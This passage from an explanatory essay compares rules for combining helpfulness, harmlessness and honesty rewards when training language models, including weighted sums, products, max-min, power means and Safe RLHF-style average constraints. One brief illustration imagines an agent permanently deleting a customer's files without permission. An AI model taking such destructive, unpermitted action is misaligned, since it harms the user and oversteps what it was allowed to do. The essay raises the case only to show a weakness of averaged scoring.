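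The method's results were less clearly good at the minimum. Its worst score was higher than MaxMin-RLHF's on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but lower on harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146). With two groups, one at p = 0.5 and the other concerned only with the lowest score, the method came closer to the shared target than a variant of max-min training in seven of ten settings.

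Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, leave p unspecified and produce a portfolio, a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every p from minus infinity to 1. Their algorithm starts by finding the best policy for a very low p. It then raises p until it can no longer guarantee that this policy reaches, say, 90% of the best possible power mean, adds the best policy for the new p, and repeats this until p reaches 1. With three objectives and a 90% guarantee, it can start at p ≈ −10.4, because the best policy there is also within 10% of the best for every lower p and for the minimum itself.

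They prove that the number of policies grows at most in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/a)

where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, and a is the guaranteed fraction. The number of objectives doesn't appear in the bound. They tested the algorithm on three problems in which the objectives stood for different groups of people or different routes. One was sharing out aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster, another was choosing which mothers in an Indian health programme should get a call from a health worker, and the third was a simulated taxi with four routes to serve. The table shows the fraction of the best possible power mean that each portfolio reached at its worst value of p.

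| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |

The algorithm chooses each portfolio separately, so a larger one can do worse, as in the taxi problem. No portfolio needed more than ten policies to get close to 1.

How much p matters therefore depends on the problem. In the health programme, a single policy was within 8% of the best for every value of p. In the taxi problem, a developer with a single policy could lose a third of what was possible. Picking values of p at random didn't help much there, since even ten values reached only 0.65.

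A small loss in the power mean can also hide a large difference in what people receive. In one portfolio for the health programme, the three policies had similar guarantees but favoured different age groups and levels of education. The sedative example shows the same thing. B alone reaches at least 90% of the best value for every p, and B and C together reach at least 97.5%. A developer unsure about p could therefore drop A and lose at most 2.5%, even when judged by the average, which ranks A first. A and C have similar totals at p = 1, but one of them could put the user in hospital.

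### Is p easier to justify than a rule?

A critic could object that the power mean replaces one debatable choice with another. A developer who can't justify choosing the sum over the product has no obvious reason to prefer p = 0.5 to p = −0.5. Separate curves make this problem worse, because each one adds thresholds and slopes that have no natural values. The example above uses nines and threes because they gave a sensible order for a handful of responses, and someone who wanted a different order could have picked other numbers.

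The usual reply is that the developer has to choose p anyway, since adding the scores means choosing p = 1 even if no one has thought about it. Stating p openly lets other people see the choice and argue about it. The developer can also change p without designing a new rule, or try several values to see whether the results differ. A portfolio lets people compare a few actual policies instead of debating an exponent. Researchers have also tried to learn p from people's choices.

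The reply is convincing for the power mean, where one number sets an exchange rate that a non-specialist can judge. Most people have no opinion about p = −1, but they can say whether harmlessness should count four times as much as helpfulness when its score is half that of helpfulness. The reply is weaker for a set of separate curves, because the judgement is spread over several thresholds and slopes, and few people outside the development team are likely to check them all.

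## Could a weighted sum with the right weights do the same job?

Judging by the sedative example, the choice of rule hardly matters. If helpfulness and honesty equally split the weight not given to harmlessness, the weighted sum picks A when harmlessness has less than 0.37 of the total weight, C when it has between 0.37 and 0.47, and B when it has more. The product picked C and max-min picked B, so a developer could have got either result from the sum by changing one number, the weight on harmlessness.

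A weighted sum does less well at matching the other rules when the same weights have to handle many different sets of responses. How well it matches them also depends on whether a developer combines the scores of each response or averages over many responses. If the right weights always worked, they would express everything a developer values, and the other rules would only be roundabout ways of setting them.

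### Weights fitted to one menu

With weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.3 for honesty and 0.4 for harmlessness, C has the highest weighted sum at 0.625, against 0.610 for A and 0.600 for B. Suppose the model then improves and can also write response D (1, 1, 0.10), which is perfectly helpful and honest but as dangerous as A. D now has the highest sum, at 0.640, but it still loses under the product and max-min rules. With equal weights, D's product is 0.10, against 0.238 for C, and its lowest score is 0.10, against 0.60 for B.

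The developer could raise the weight again. C beats D if harmlessness has more than 0.43 of the total weight, and it still beats B up to 0.47, so 0.45 works for both menus. But the range of suitable weights has shrunk by more than half, and one more response could eliminate it. If the model can also write a response that scores (1, 1, 0.20), C cannot win at any weight on harmlessness as long as the other two objectives have equal weights. C still has the highest product. (A weight of 0.77 would exclude any response at 0.10 when one at 0.40 is available, but it distorts the choice between safe responses, as the tax example showed.)

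A weighted sum cannot reproduce some pairs of choices, whatever its weights. For example, two edits might each add 0.15 to helpfulness and take 0.10 from harmlessness. The first changes a safe response from (0.60, 0.80, 0.95) to (0.75, 0.80, 0.85), and the second changes a dangerous one from (0.60, 0.80, 0.15) to (0.75, 0.80, 0.05). The first edit raises the product from 0.456 to 0.510, while the second lowers it from 0.072 to 0.030, so a product rule would accept only the first. Max-min would do the same. The weighted sum changes by 0.15w₁ − 0.10w₃ both times, so with any given weights it would accept both edits or neither.

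A developer could use one set of weights for safe responses and another for dangerous ones. That would work, but the combined rule would no longer be a weighted sum. It would be a curve with a bend, like the transformed scores in the last section.

### An option that no weights select

Weights can fail even on a single menu. Take two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and three possible responses to a risky request. A full answer scores (1, 0.1), a refusal scores (0.1, 1) and a partial answer scores (0.5, 0.5). If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are

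full answer: 0.1 + 0.9w
refusal: 1 − 0.9w
partial answer: 0.5

The first two scores always add up to 1.1, so the larger is at least 0.55. The partial answer always scores 0.5, so it loses at every weight, although it is Pareto-optimal. With equal weights, it wins under the product (0.25 against 0.10 for each of the others) and under max-min (0.5 against 0.1).

An option is supported if it comes first under some set of weights, and unsupported if it never does. On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical one, responses with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and changing the weights tilts the line. The winner is the last response the line touches as it moves away from the origin. The segment between the full answer and the refusal passes through (0.55, 0.55), just beyond the partial answer. The partial answer is therefore unsupported, because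 the line, whatever its tilt, passes it before reaching the last of the other two.

The product replaces the weighted sum's straight line with a curve that bends towards the origin. The curve through the partial answer contains every point whose scores multiply to 0.25. At a helpfulness of 1, the curve is at a harmlessness of 0.25, so the full answer, with a harmlessness of 0.1, lies below it. Max-min replaces the line with a right-angled corner. Both rules can select an option in a dent between two extreme options, which a weighted sum cannot do.

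The Pareto-optimal options form the Pareto frontier. If the frontier bulges outwards everywhere, it is convex and all its options are supported. If it has a dent, the options inside the dent are unsupported. With three objectives, the line becomes a flat plane, but the argument is the same. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes the possible winners under positive weights as the policies on the convex hull, the tightest dent-free shape that contains every option.

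Even a supported answer may be hard to find in practice. If the partial answer improved to (0.56, 0.56), it would win only when the weight on helpfulness was between about 0.489 and 0.511. A developer would find it by trying weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but would miss it by trying only 0.45 and 0.55.

### The same three responses, on average

So far the model has had to choose one response. Suppose it gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half. It then averages 0.55 on each objective, which is higher than it would score by always giving the partial answer.

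| Model | Product of averages | Lowest average | Average product | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between full answer and refusal | **0.3025** | **0.55** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always gives the partial answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | **0.25** | **0.50** |

Applied to averages, even max-min prefers the alternating model, every one of whose responses is a severe failure on one objective. Applied to each response, max-min and the product both prefer the partial answer. (Whether it can be consistent to prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes is a separate dispute, about choice under risk.)

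This can also happen when the model always treats the same prompt in the same way. If it answered half of its prompts in full and refused the other half, its averages over all prompts would be the same.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long known about this problem. They call the average of the combined scores the expected scalarised return, and the combination of the averages the scalarised expected return. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy's averages are 50% higher than another's on both objectives, yet it scores zero after scalarisation in every episode. The survey recommends combining scores within each episode when a policy will run only a few times or when each episode serves a different person. A patient, for instance, gets one course of treatment and gains nothing from the average over other patients. *Expected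 Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) similarly recommends combining the averages if the user benefits from many runs of the policy, and combining each run's scores if the benefit comes from one run.

For an AI assistant, the right choice probably depends on the objective. Computing costs add up, so a short response can offset a long one on the developer's bill. But refusing to help one user doesn't reduce the harm done to another. The rule should therefore usually use each response's harmlessness score, even if it uses the average cost.

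For systems that act over many steps, designers also have to decide how much of the task counts as one "response". *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, applying the rule at every step and adding up the results. This suits cases where a bad combination of scores is dangerous as soon as it occurs. For example, if an agent permanently deletes a customer's files without permission and then spends an hour being extremely cautious, its scores may still be balanced over the whole task.

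#### Average safety in language models

*Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models to be helpful within a safety limit, shows how the average can enter almost unnoticed. It scores responses with one model for helpfulness and another for cost, meaning harmfulness. The original aim was to keep every possible response within the limit. Since that is hard to guarantee, *Safe RLHF* instead requires

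average cost ≤ τ

where τ is the limit, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes it. A safe response has a negative cost and an unsafe one has a positive cost. If half of a model's responses cost −3 and the other half cost +2, the average is −0.5, and the model meets a limit of zero while half of its responses are unsafe.

This can happen with real models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it "safety compensation". In one of its experiments, the starting model's average cost was already below the limit, but nearly half of its prompt–response pairs were unsafe. The paper applies the safety constraint to each pair instead, so that very safe responses no longer offset unsafe ones. Other successors to *Safe RLHF* still constrain the responses as a whole, but more strictly.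 HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD compares whole distributions of cost instead of averages.

Averages can also hide whether the same responses succeed on both objectives. A coding agent that writes working code on 70% of tasks and secure code on 70% may do both on anything from 40% to 70% of them. In general, if f and s are the two success rates, the rate of joint success lies between f + s − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of f and s, as Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) state in *Harmony Harness*. When they improved an agent for security alone, 70.0% of its solutions worked and 66.7% were secure, but only 46.7% were both. If each success scores 1 and each failure 0, multiplying the two scores for each response and averaging the products gives this joint rate.

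### Matching any rule on averages

The alternating model suggests that a weighted sum can do the same job as any other rule applied to averages, as long as a model can mix policies freely.

Mixing two policies in different proportions gives every point on the straight segment between their averages, so the set of achievable averages is convex and its frontier never curves inward.

Take any rule that prefers higher averages on every objective, such as a product or a minimum, and let S* be the achievable averages it ranks first. No achievable point is higher than S* on every objective, or the rule would have preferred that point. The achievable averages and the points higher than S* on every objective are therefore two convex sets with no points in common, so by a standard theorem a flat boundary can separate them. The direction at right angles to this boundary gives a set of weights. None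 of them is negative, because the higher points extend without limit in the direction of every objective. Under these weights, no achievable averages have a higher weighted sum than S*.

Luo and Pappas (2026) prove a more detailed version in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, for decision problems with finitely many states and actions. The achievable averages form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always does the same thing in the same state, and every Pareto-optimal corner comes from a policy that is best under some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. The best averages under another rule may lie in the middle of a face, where the model has to mix policies, but never more than there are objectives.

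#### The weights behind the Nash product

For the Nash product, a short calculation gives the weights. Let wᵢ be the product's own weights and Sᵢ* the averages at its optimum. If the model moves a small fraction t of the way towards another policy with averages Sᵢ, the logarithm of the product changes by about

t × [w₁(S₁ − S₁*)/S₁* + … + wₙ(Sₙ − Sₙ*)/Sₙ*]

At the optimum, no such change can be positive. The optimal policy therefore also maximizes the weighted sum v₁S₁ + … + vₙSₙ, where

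vᵢ = wᵢ/Sᵢ*

When the wᵢ are equal, these weights are proportional to the ones that FairDICE learns at α = 1.

If a model can mix A, B and C, it gets the highest equal-weight product of averages by writing C about 82% of the time and B the rest. The averages are then 0.804, 0.682 and 0.437, so the implied weights, rescaled to add up to one, are about 0.25, 0.29 and 0.46. Under these weights, B and C each total 0.60 and A totals 0.56.

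The implied weights are the same for every response, so the product of averages treats single responses much as a weighted sum does. If an assistant averages 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, the implied weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Replacing one refusal at (0.1, 1) with a full answer at (1, 0.1) gains 0.9 × 1.25 ≈ 1.13 for helpfulness and loses 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1.00 for harmlessness, so it raises the product of the averages even though it introduces a severe failure. A high harmlessness average lowers the weight on harmlessness, so an assistant's good safety record makes the rule penalize the next dangerous answer less.

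#### The weights behind max-min

Max-min isn't smooth, so its weights come from a game. An adversary chooses the weights to make the weighted sum as low as possible, and the developer chooses the policy to make it as high as possible. If the developer has to commit first, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest average, and the developer's best result is the max-min value. A minimax theorem says that the order makes no difference when policies can mix:

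max over policies of the lowest average = min over weights of the best achievable weighted sum

In the example with three responses, if an adversary puts all the weight on harmlessness, the developer can score 1 by always refusing. If all the weight is on helpfulness, the developer can score 1 by giving full answers. The adversary does best with equal weights, which limit the developer to 0.55, the lowest average of the alternating model. These weights turn max-min into a weighted sum.

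Wang and colleagues use this result in *MPO* to apply max-min to language models without new reinforcement learning. They include the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, which keeps the theorem valid. Once the weights λ₁, …, λₙ are fixed, a developer can build the combined policy from models already trained on single objectives, so only the weights remain unknown. For a prompt x, let πₖ(y) be the probability that the model trained on objective k gives response y, and define

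Z(x, λ) = total over all responses of π₁(y)^λ₁ × … × πₙ(y)^λₙ

The adversary's weights minimize the average of log Z over prompts. The algorithm starts with equal weights, samples responses from the reference model, estimates how log Z changes with each weight and adjusts the weights accordingly.

They first put the rewards on a common scale, because an objective that always scored lower than the others would otherwise take all the weight. They tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B with two objectives and Qwen 2.5 7B with three, and report results comparable to or better than those of MaxMin-RLHF, using much less computation.

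Constraints on averages work in a similar way. *Safe RLHF* enforces its limit by the Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training, raising it when the average cost is above the limit. If training converges, the policy has been trained on a weighted sum with weights set by the algorithm. "Maximize helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm" and "add helpfulness and harmlessness" can therefore lead to the same model.

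A weighted sum cannot do the same job as a rule applied to each response separately. The model that always gives the partial answer averages (0.5, 0.5). The alternating model beats it on both objectives, so the partial answer's averages are not Pareto-optimal once the model can mix answers, and no weighted sum selects them. A developer who wants the partial answer has to score each response with a rule other than a weighted sum.

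### Limits of the equivalence

With the right weights, the desired policy has the highest sum, but other policies may tie with it. Under the implied weights for the Nash product, B, C and every mixture of them have the same sum, so maximizing it doesn't favor writing C 82% of the time. With equal weights in the other example, a model that always writes the full answer ties with the alternating model, even though its lowest average is 0.1 and the alternating model's is 0.55.

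The penalty for moving away from the reference model removes such ties, because it makes one mixture better than all the others. If the three responses start out equally probable and β = 0.1, training on the equal-weight sum produces a policy that gives the full answer about 38% of the time, the refusal about 38% and the partial answer about 23%. Max-min on averages, with the same penalty, produces the same policy. The partial answer's share is 96% if the reward is each response's lowest score, and 76% if it is the geometric mean of the response's scores.

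Small errors in the weights can matter a lot near a tie. Without a penalty, the best policy jumps from always refusing to always answering in full as the weight on helpfulness passes 0.5. With the penalty at β = 0.1, raising that weight from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the share of full answers from 38% to 56%. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can be random, but the developer has less control over which one it returns. If policies must be deterministic, the paper shows by example that the sum can miss some of them. The paper recommends the Chebyshev rule for both reasons.

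A more practical difficulty is that the developer can't calculate the right weights before training, because the formula wᵢ/Sᵢ* contains the averages at the optimum, which nobody knows yet. These averages also change with the prompts and the model's abilities. The other rules adjust their implied weights as training proceeds, while a fixed weighted sum keeps the ones it started with.

Xiong and Singh's projection method deals with both problems. It recalculates the weights in every round. In the theoretical version, the final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, so it can reach the middle of a face that each single round would miss.

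Finally, the equivalence applies to the best policy, and training usually ends at a different one. Two rewards with the same optimum can still lead a model along different paths, and it may get stuck at different points. A developer's choice of rule therefore also affects the search for a policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Where published methods aggregate

Papers often name their rule without emphasizing the level at which they apply it. Some methods that share a rule apply it at different levels.

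| Method | Rule | What the rule combines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safe completion | Product | Scores of each response |
| Log-sigmoid rewards | Product of probabilities | Scores of each response |
| *MINT* | Max-min | Scores of each response |
| Maxmin-GRPO | Max-min | Averages over the responses sampled for one prompt |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Max-min | Averages over all prompts |
| *MPO* | Max-min | Averages over all prompts |
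| FairDICE | Power-mean family | Average returns over many runs |
| Projection method | Power mean | Averages over all prompts |

With perfect optimization, the last four methods could only return policies that a weighted sum would also rank first. Their advantage is that they find the weights automatically, which may be very useful. The first three methods can select responses that no weighted sum would. Maxmin-GRPO falls in between, since it lets good and bad responses to the same prompt offset each other but evaluates each prompt separately.

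Averages are easier to defend when the minimum is taken over groups of people, as in MaxMin-RLHF. If each group uses the assistant many times, a group's average reward is some indication of how well the assistant serves that group.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also combines averages across groups of people, using the sum, the Nash product and max-min. In its example, each half of a population gives its favourite option a reward of 1, the other half's favourite a reward of 0, and a compromise a reward of 0.5. With equal weights, the sum is the same for all three options, while the product and max-min select the compromise. But the compromise lies exactly on the line between the two favourites, so tossing a coin between them gives both groups the same average of 0.5. The compromise wins outright only because the analysis is limited to deterministic policies.

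The level of aggregation also affects how to read experiments. In Xiong and Singh's tests, the baseline that usually came last combined the rewards of each response, but they scored every method by how far its average rewards were from a target. That score measures what their own method optimizes, and it doesn't measure whether a method avoids responses that are good on one objective and terrible on another. A fair comparison would also have to report scores for each response.

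### Do real frontiers have dents?

The guarantee that the Chebyshev rule can reach unsupported options is valuable only if such options exist. Yu and colleagues looked for them while improving a coding agent's harness, the software around a language model that supplies its instructions, tools and checks. Gemini 3.6 Flash both solved the tasks and proposed changes to the harness. The search kept several harnesses at once, each the best found so far under a Chebyshev rule with its own weights for working code and secure code.

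They treat whether a frontier has dents as an empirical question. On SecRepoBench, a set of tasks that require completing real C and C++ projects without a known vulnerability, the frontier contained only two harnesses after the first two rounds of a simplified search. Their percentages of working and secure solutions were (70.0, 70.0) and (56.7, 76.7). In the third round, a single harness reached (70.0, 76.7), the best value found for each objective, so any rule that rewards higher scores would choose it, whatever the weights. On BaxBench, where the tasks are to build complete web applications, the frontier again had two harnesses. A frontier with only two options cannot have a dent, because each wins under some weights.

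The Chebyshev rule still seemed to help the search. With the rest of the system unchanged, it led to a harness that solved 76.7% of the SecRepoBench tasks both correctly and securely, compared with 70.0% for the weighted sum. Most of the difference was in security (93.3% against 73.3%), but the Chebyshev harness also wrote more working code (76.7% against 70.0%). A weighted sum with any positive weights would therefore have ranked the Chebyshev harness first, but the search using the weighted sum didn't find it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the weighted sum accepts whichever improvement is easiest at each step, while the Chebyshev rule keeps the search focused on the objective that is furthest behind.

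These results come from 30 tasks and three runs, so the gap in joint success is about two tasks. The other components mattered at least as much as the rule. Without them, the Chebyshev search reached 63.3%, less than the weighted sum achieved with them. Yu and colleagues expect unsupported options to matter more where the two objectives conflict, for example when a security fix breaks older tests that the code still has to pass.

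## What must the scores mean for each rule to make sense?

The scores of A, B and C all run from 0 to 1, and the rules have treated 0.60 for helpfulness as equivalent to 0.60 for harmlessness, but graders don't guarantee that equivalence. A developer could mark harmlessness out of 10, or start its scale at 1 instead of 0, without learning anything new about the responses. Depending on the rule, either change can still alter which response wins.

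### Rescaling and shifting the scores

Suppose the developer multiplies every harmlessness score by 10 and keeps the weights equal. The sums become 2.90 for A, 7.20 for B and 5.55 for C, so the weighted sum now picks B instead of A. The product still picks C, because every product is ten times larger. Max-min switches from B to A, the most dangerous response, because the lowest scores are now 0.95 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.70 for C.

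If the developer instead adds 1 to the original harmlessness scores, every sum rises by 1 and A still wins. The product and worst-case rules both switch to A, because the products become 0.993 for A, 0.576 for B and 0.833 for C, and the lowest scores are again 0.95, 0.60 and 0.70.

| Change | Sum picks | Product picks | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B |
| Multiply harmlessness by 10 | B | C | A |
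| Add 1 to harmlessness | A | A | A |
| Add 4 to every score | A | A | B |
| Take the square root of every score | C | C | B |

The sum needs comparable units. A developer who uses it must be able to say how much a gain of 0.1 in harmlessness is worth in helpfulness, but it doesn't matter where either scale starts. The product needs a meaningful zero point on each scale, but the units don't affect the ranking. Max-min needs comparable levels. The developer must be able to say that 0.60 for harmlessness is better than 0.50 for helpfulness, but not by how much. With the Chebyshev rule, the developer supplies the comparison through the targets and weights, which have to change whenever a scale does.

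Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example from game theory in which two players lose by acting selfishly. They measure the loss as the ratio of the best possible total payoff to the total the players actually reach. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change how anyone plays, but it raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.625. If the ratio compares products of the two players' payoffs instead of totals, it stays at 2.25 after the tripling.

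### Which comparisons allow which rules

Economists met this problem when they tried to combine the well-being of different people. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed making it precise by listing the changes to the scores that preserve their real information, then requiring the ranking of options to stay the same under all of them. The fewer comparisons the scores support, the longer this list is, and the fewer rules meet this requirement.

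The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out several conditions that the main theorems share. There are at least three options, and the rule must give a complete and consistent ranking whatever the scores are. An option that is better on every objective must rank higher. The ranking of two options must depend only on their own scores, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, add continuity, so that tiny changes in the scores cannot cause jumps in the ranking. The results below come mainly from Sen, Kevin Roberts, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers.

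| What is comparable across objectives | Changes that must not matter | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Units | One multiplier for all scores, a separate shift for each objective | Weighted sum |
| Levels, but not units | The same increasing transformation of all scores | Max-min, given two further conditions |
| Nothing | A separate multiplier and shift for each objective | Ranking by a single objective |
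| Nothing, but every score is positive and zero is meaningful | A separate multiplier for each objective | Nash product |
| Levels and units | One multiplier and one shift for all scores | The average, adjusted for how uneven the scores are |

The result for units has a short proof. Because each scale can start anywhere, we can subtract response Y's scores from those of both X and Y without affecting their ranking. Y then scores zero on every objective and X's scores are the original differences, so the ranking can depend only on those differences. We call a change in the scores neutral if it makes a response neither better nor worse. Two neutral changes in a row are also neutral. Half of a neutral change is neutral too, because if half were an improvement, making it twice would also be an improvement. Assuming continuity, every multiple of a neutral change is neutral, so the neutral changes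 form a plane. The direction at right angles to that plane gives the weights of a weighted sum.

Taking logarithms turns this argument into a proof for the product. Multiplying a positive score by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so the same argument gives a weighted sum of logarithms, that is, a weighted product. Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark studied this case in 1997, and Shilov, Elokda and colleagues state the result for engineers in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025). If the zero point of each score is also arbitrary, the product fails, and the only rule left is ranking by one objective. The product works again if the ranking may also depend on one fixed benchmark outcome and the rule measures every gain from it.

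When only the levels of scores are comparable across objectives, a rule that treats all objectives alike must rank options by the score at one position in the order, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. Of these rules, only max-min also meets the equity condition that moving some of a high score to a lower one, without reversing their order, never makes an option worse.

If both the levels and the units of the scores are comparable across objectives, many compromises between the sum and the minimum are possible. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that an impartial rule must be either leximin or the plain sum, except perhaps in how it breaks ties in the sum, if it also meets two more conditions. The first is separability, which requires that objectives on which all the options tie have no influence on the ranking. The second is a weak requirement of equity.

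The power mean needs still more information. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves its ranking unchanged, but adding the same number to every score can change it, as the table above shows for the product. The scores therefore need a common unit and a common zero, and *Notes to Social Choice Theory* (List, 2013) adds that they must be positive. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) identifies which values of p each type of comparison allows. Comparable units allow only p = 1, and comparable levels allow only the two extremes, the minimum and the maximum. A common unit and zero allow any p.

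Hall and colleagues illustrate this with a grid operator who has to limit the output of several solar owners. If the owners have identical installations and tariffs, a lost unit of power costs each of them the same, and the operator can minimize the total loss. If the costs differ and the operator can't check them, the Nash product is appropriate, with a complete shutdown as the benchmark. If the operator can tell only who is worse off, max-min is appropriate. They recommend that designers publish the comparison they relied on along with the rule.

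A developer could do the same for an AI system, though the theorems don't require it. Someone who prefers another rule can reject one of the conditions, and impartiality is less compelling between helpfulness and harmlessness than between two people. But the theorems do rule out using a comparison without grounds for it.

### What a reward model leaves undetermined

Reward models are a good test, because the way they learn determines what their scores can mean. The Bradley–Terry model predicts which of two responses to a prompt x people will prefer, using only the difference between the two rewards, r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Now add to every reward a constant c(x), which can differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt. The difference becomes

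[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

People compare only responses to the same prompt, so every predicted probability stays the same whichever constant is added, and no amount of data can determine which constant is right. The network still outputs a definite number, but training sets its zero point arbitrarily.

With several reward models, each has its own constant. The weighted sum becomes

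w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ + (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ)

The part in brackets is the same for every response to the prompt, so the ranking doesn't change. Nor does training, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean. For a product of two rewards, though,

(r₁ + c₁)(r₂ + c₂) = r₁r₂ + c₂r₁ + c₁r₂ + c₁c₂

The two middle terms depend on the response. They form a weighted sum whose weights are the arbitrary constants.

For example, suppose one response gets 3.5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another gets 2 for both. The first has the higher sum (4.5 against 4), but the second has the higher product (4 against 3.5) and the higher minimum (2 against 1). A harmlessness model that gave every response 3 points more would fit the same data equally well. With that model, the sum would still favour the first response (7.5 against 7), but the product (14 against 10) and the minimum (3.5 against 2) would now favour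 it too.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call scores like these translation-scale measurable, because their differences are fixed but each scale's zero point is arbitrary. The proof for the sum used only shifts of these zero points, so under the same conditions, a developer who has only Bradley–Terry rewards can use only a weighted sum.

The model fixes the size of a unit, so a difference of 1 always means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. But this doesn't mean the weights should be equal, because the unit measures how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. If 90% of reviewers prefer the clearer of two explanations, and 90% prefer the response without a lethal dose in it, the score difference is 2.2 in both cases, even though the stakes are much higher in the second.

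### Ways to supply a zero

To use a product or a minimum, a developer has to get the missing information from another source. One option is to subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, as Wang and colleagues do before applying the log-sigmoid. Both rewards contain the same constant, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

Using a reference removes the accident, but the developer has to choose the reference, and that choice can change which response wins. The two responses above can be compared by multiplying each one's chances of being preferred to the reference on each objective. If the reference scores 0 on both objectives, the balanced response wins by 0.78 to 0.71. If the developer demands more helpfulness and less harmlessness, by setting the reference at 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, the more helpful response wins by 0.36 to 0.12.

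Bargaining theory uses a single reference point that is worse for everyone than any other option. Hall and colleagues suggest that in engineering this could be a fallback such as no service at all. The natural fallback for an AI assistant is a refusal, but a refusal is nearly perfect on harmlessness, so almost any informative answer would count as a loss on that objective. Wang and colleagues therefore use a separate reference point for each objective.

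Their reference for helpfulness is a percentile of the model's own responses. They advise choosing a standard that is good, within the model's reach and in a range where the reward model is reliable. A percentile is always within reach, but it rises when the starting model is better. Using a percentile for harmlessness could be dangerous, because if every sampled answer to a prompt contains instructions for making a weapon, the answer at the 85th percentile does too.

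A third option is to replace the reward model with a written rubric that says what zero means, as OpenAI did by giving 0 to severe or definite safety violations. The rubric's numeric scale then matters as well as its descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a response with two perfect scores and a zero has a product of 0 and loses to one that scores 0.45 on all three objectives. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same two responses get 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 and 2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8 ≈ 22, so the first response wins.

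Max-min requires more of a rubric, because a 3 for honesty has to be as bad as a 3 for harmlessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in elections where voters grade the candidates. If some voters are stricter than others, an A from one may indicate no more approval than a B from another. A developer who trusts only the pass marks could count how many objectives each response fails, which requires no comparison of units or levels. But that rule treats narrowly missing a pass mark the same as failing catastrophically.

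### Normalization changes the weights

The sum needs comparable units, and developers often try to provide them by normalizing. If they subtract a constant mᵢ from each score and divide by dᵢ, objective i contributes

wᵢ(sᵢ − mᵢ)/dᵢ = (wᵢ/dᵢ)sᵢ − a constant

Its effective weight on the original scale is wᵢ/dᵢ. Choosing the divisor is therefore another way of choosing the weight.

Dividing by the range of possible scores assumes that going from worst to best matters equally on every objective. Philosophers have debated the same assumption about people, in a proposal that puts everyone's most preferred outcome at one level and everyone's least preferred at another. Daniel Hausman objected in 1995 that this isn't an attractive way to compare welfare. It could rate someone who is content with cheap food as no better off eating it than someone satisfied only by caviar is eating caviar. If a developer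 rescales each objective to the full range separately for each prompt, a trivial difference in safety between two soup recipes can count as much as the difference between a good recipe and a useless one.

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, divides by the group's standard deviation instead of the range. After summing the normalized scores, it rescales the totals over the whole batch so that adding objectives doesn't make the updates larger.

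In their first experiment, they trained small Qwen2.5 models to use software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. In an equal-weight sum, correctness can therefore change the total by six times as much as format can. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

| Model and measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | **32.8** |
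| 1.5B, correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | **80.7** |
| 3B, accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | **40.9** |
| 3B, correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | **82.2** |

Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model's accuracy was 29.3%, close to its accuracy with ordinary GRPO, but it scored 0% on format.

On the mathematics task described earlier, they compared the methods on three models and five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in ten. The largest accuracy gain was on the AIME competition, where the smallest model solved 29.4% of the problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before training, it had solved 29.8%, with much longer answers. In a programming test with three rewards, pass rates were about the same, but GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer over-long answers on all four benchmarks.

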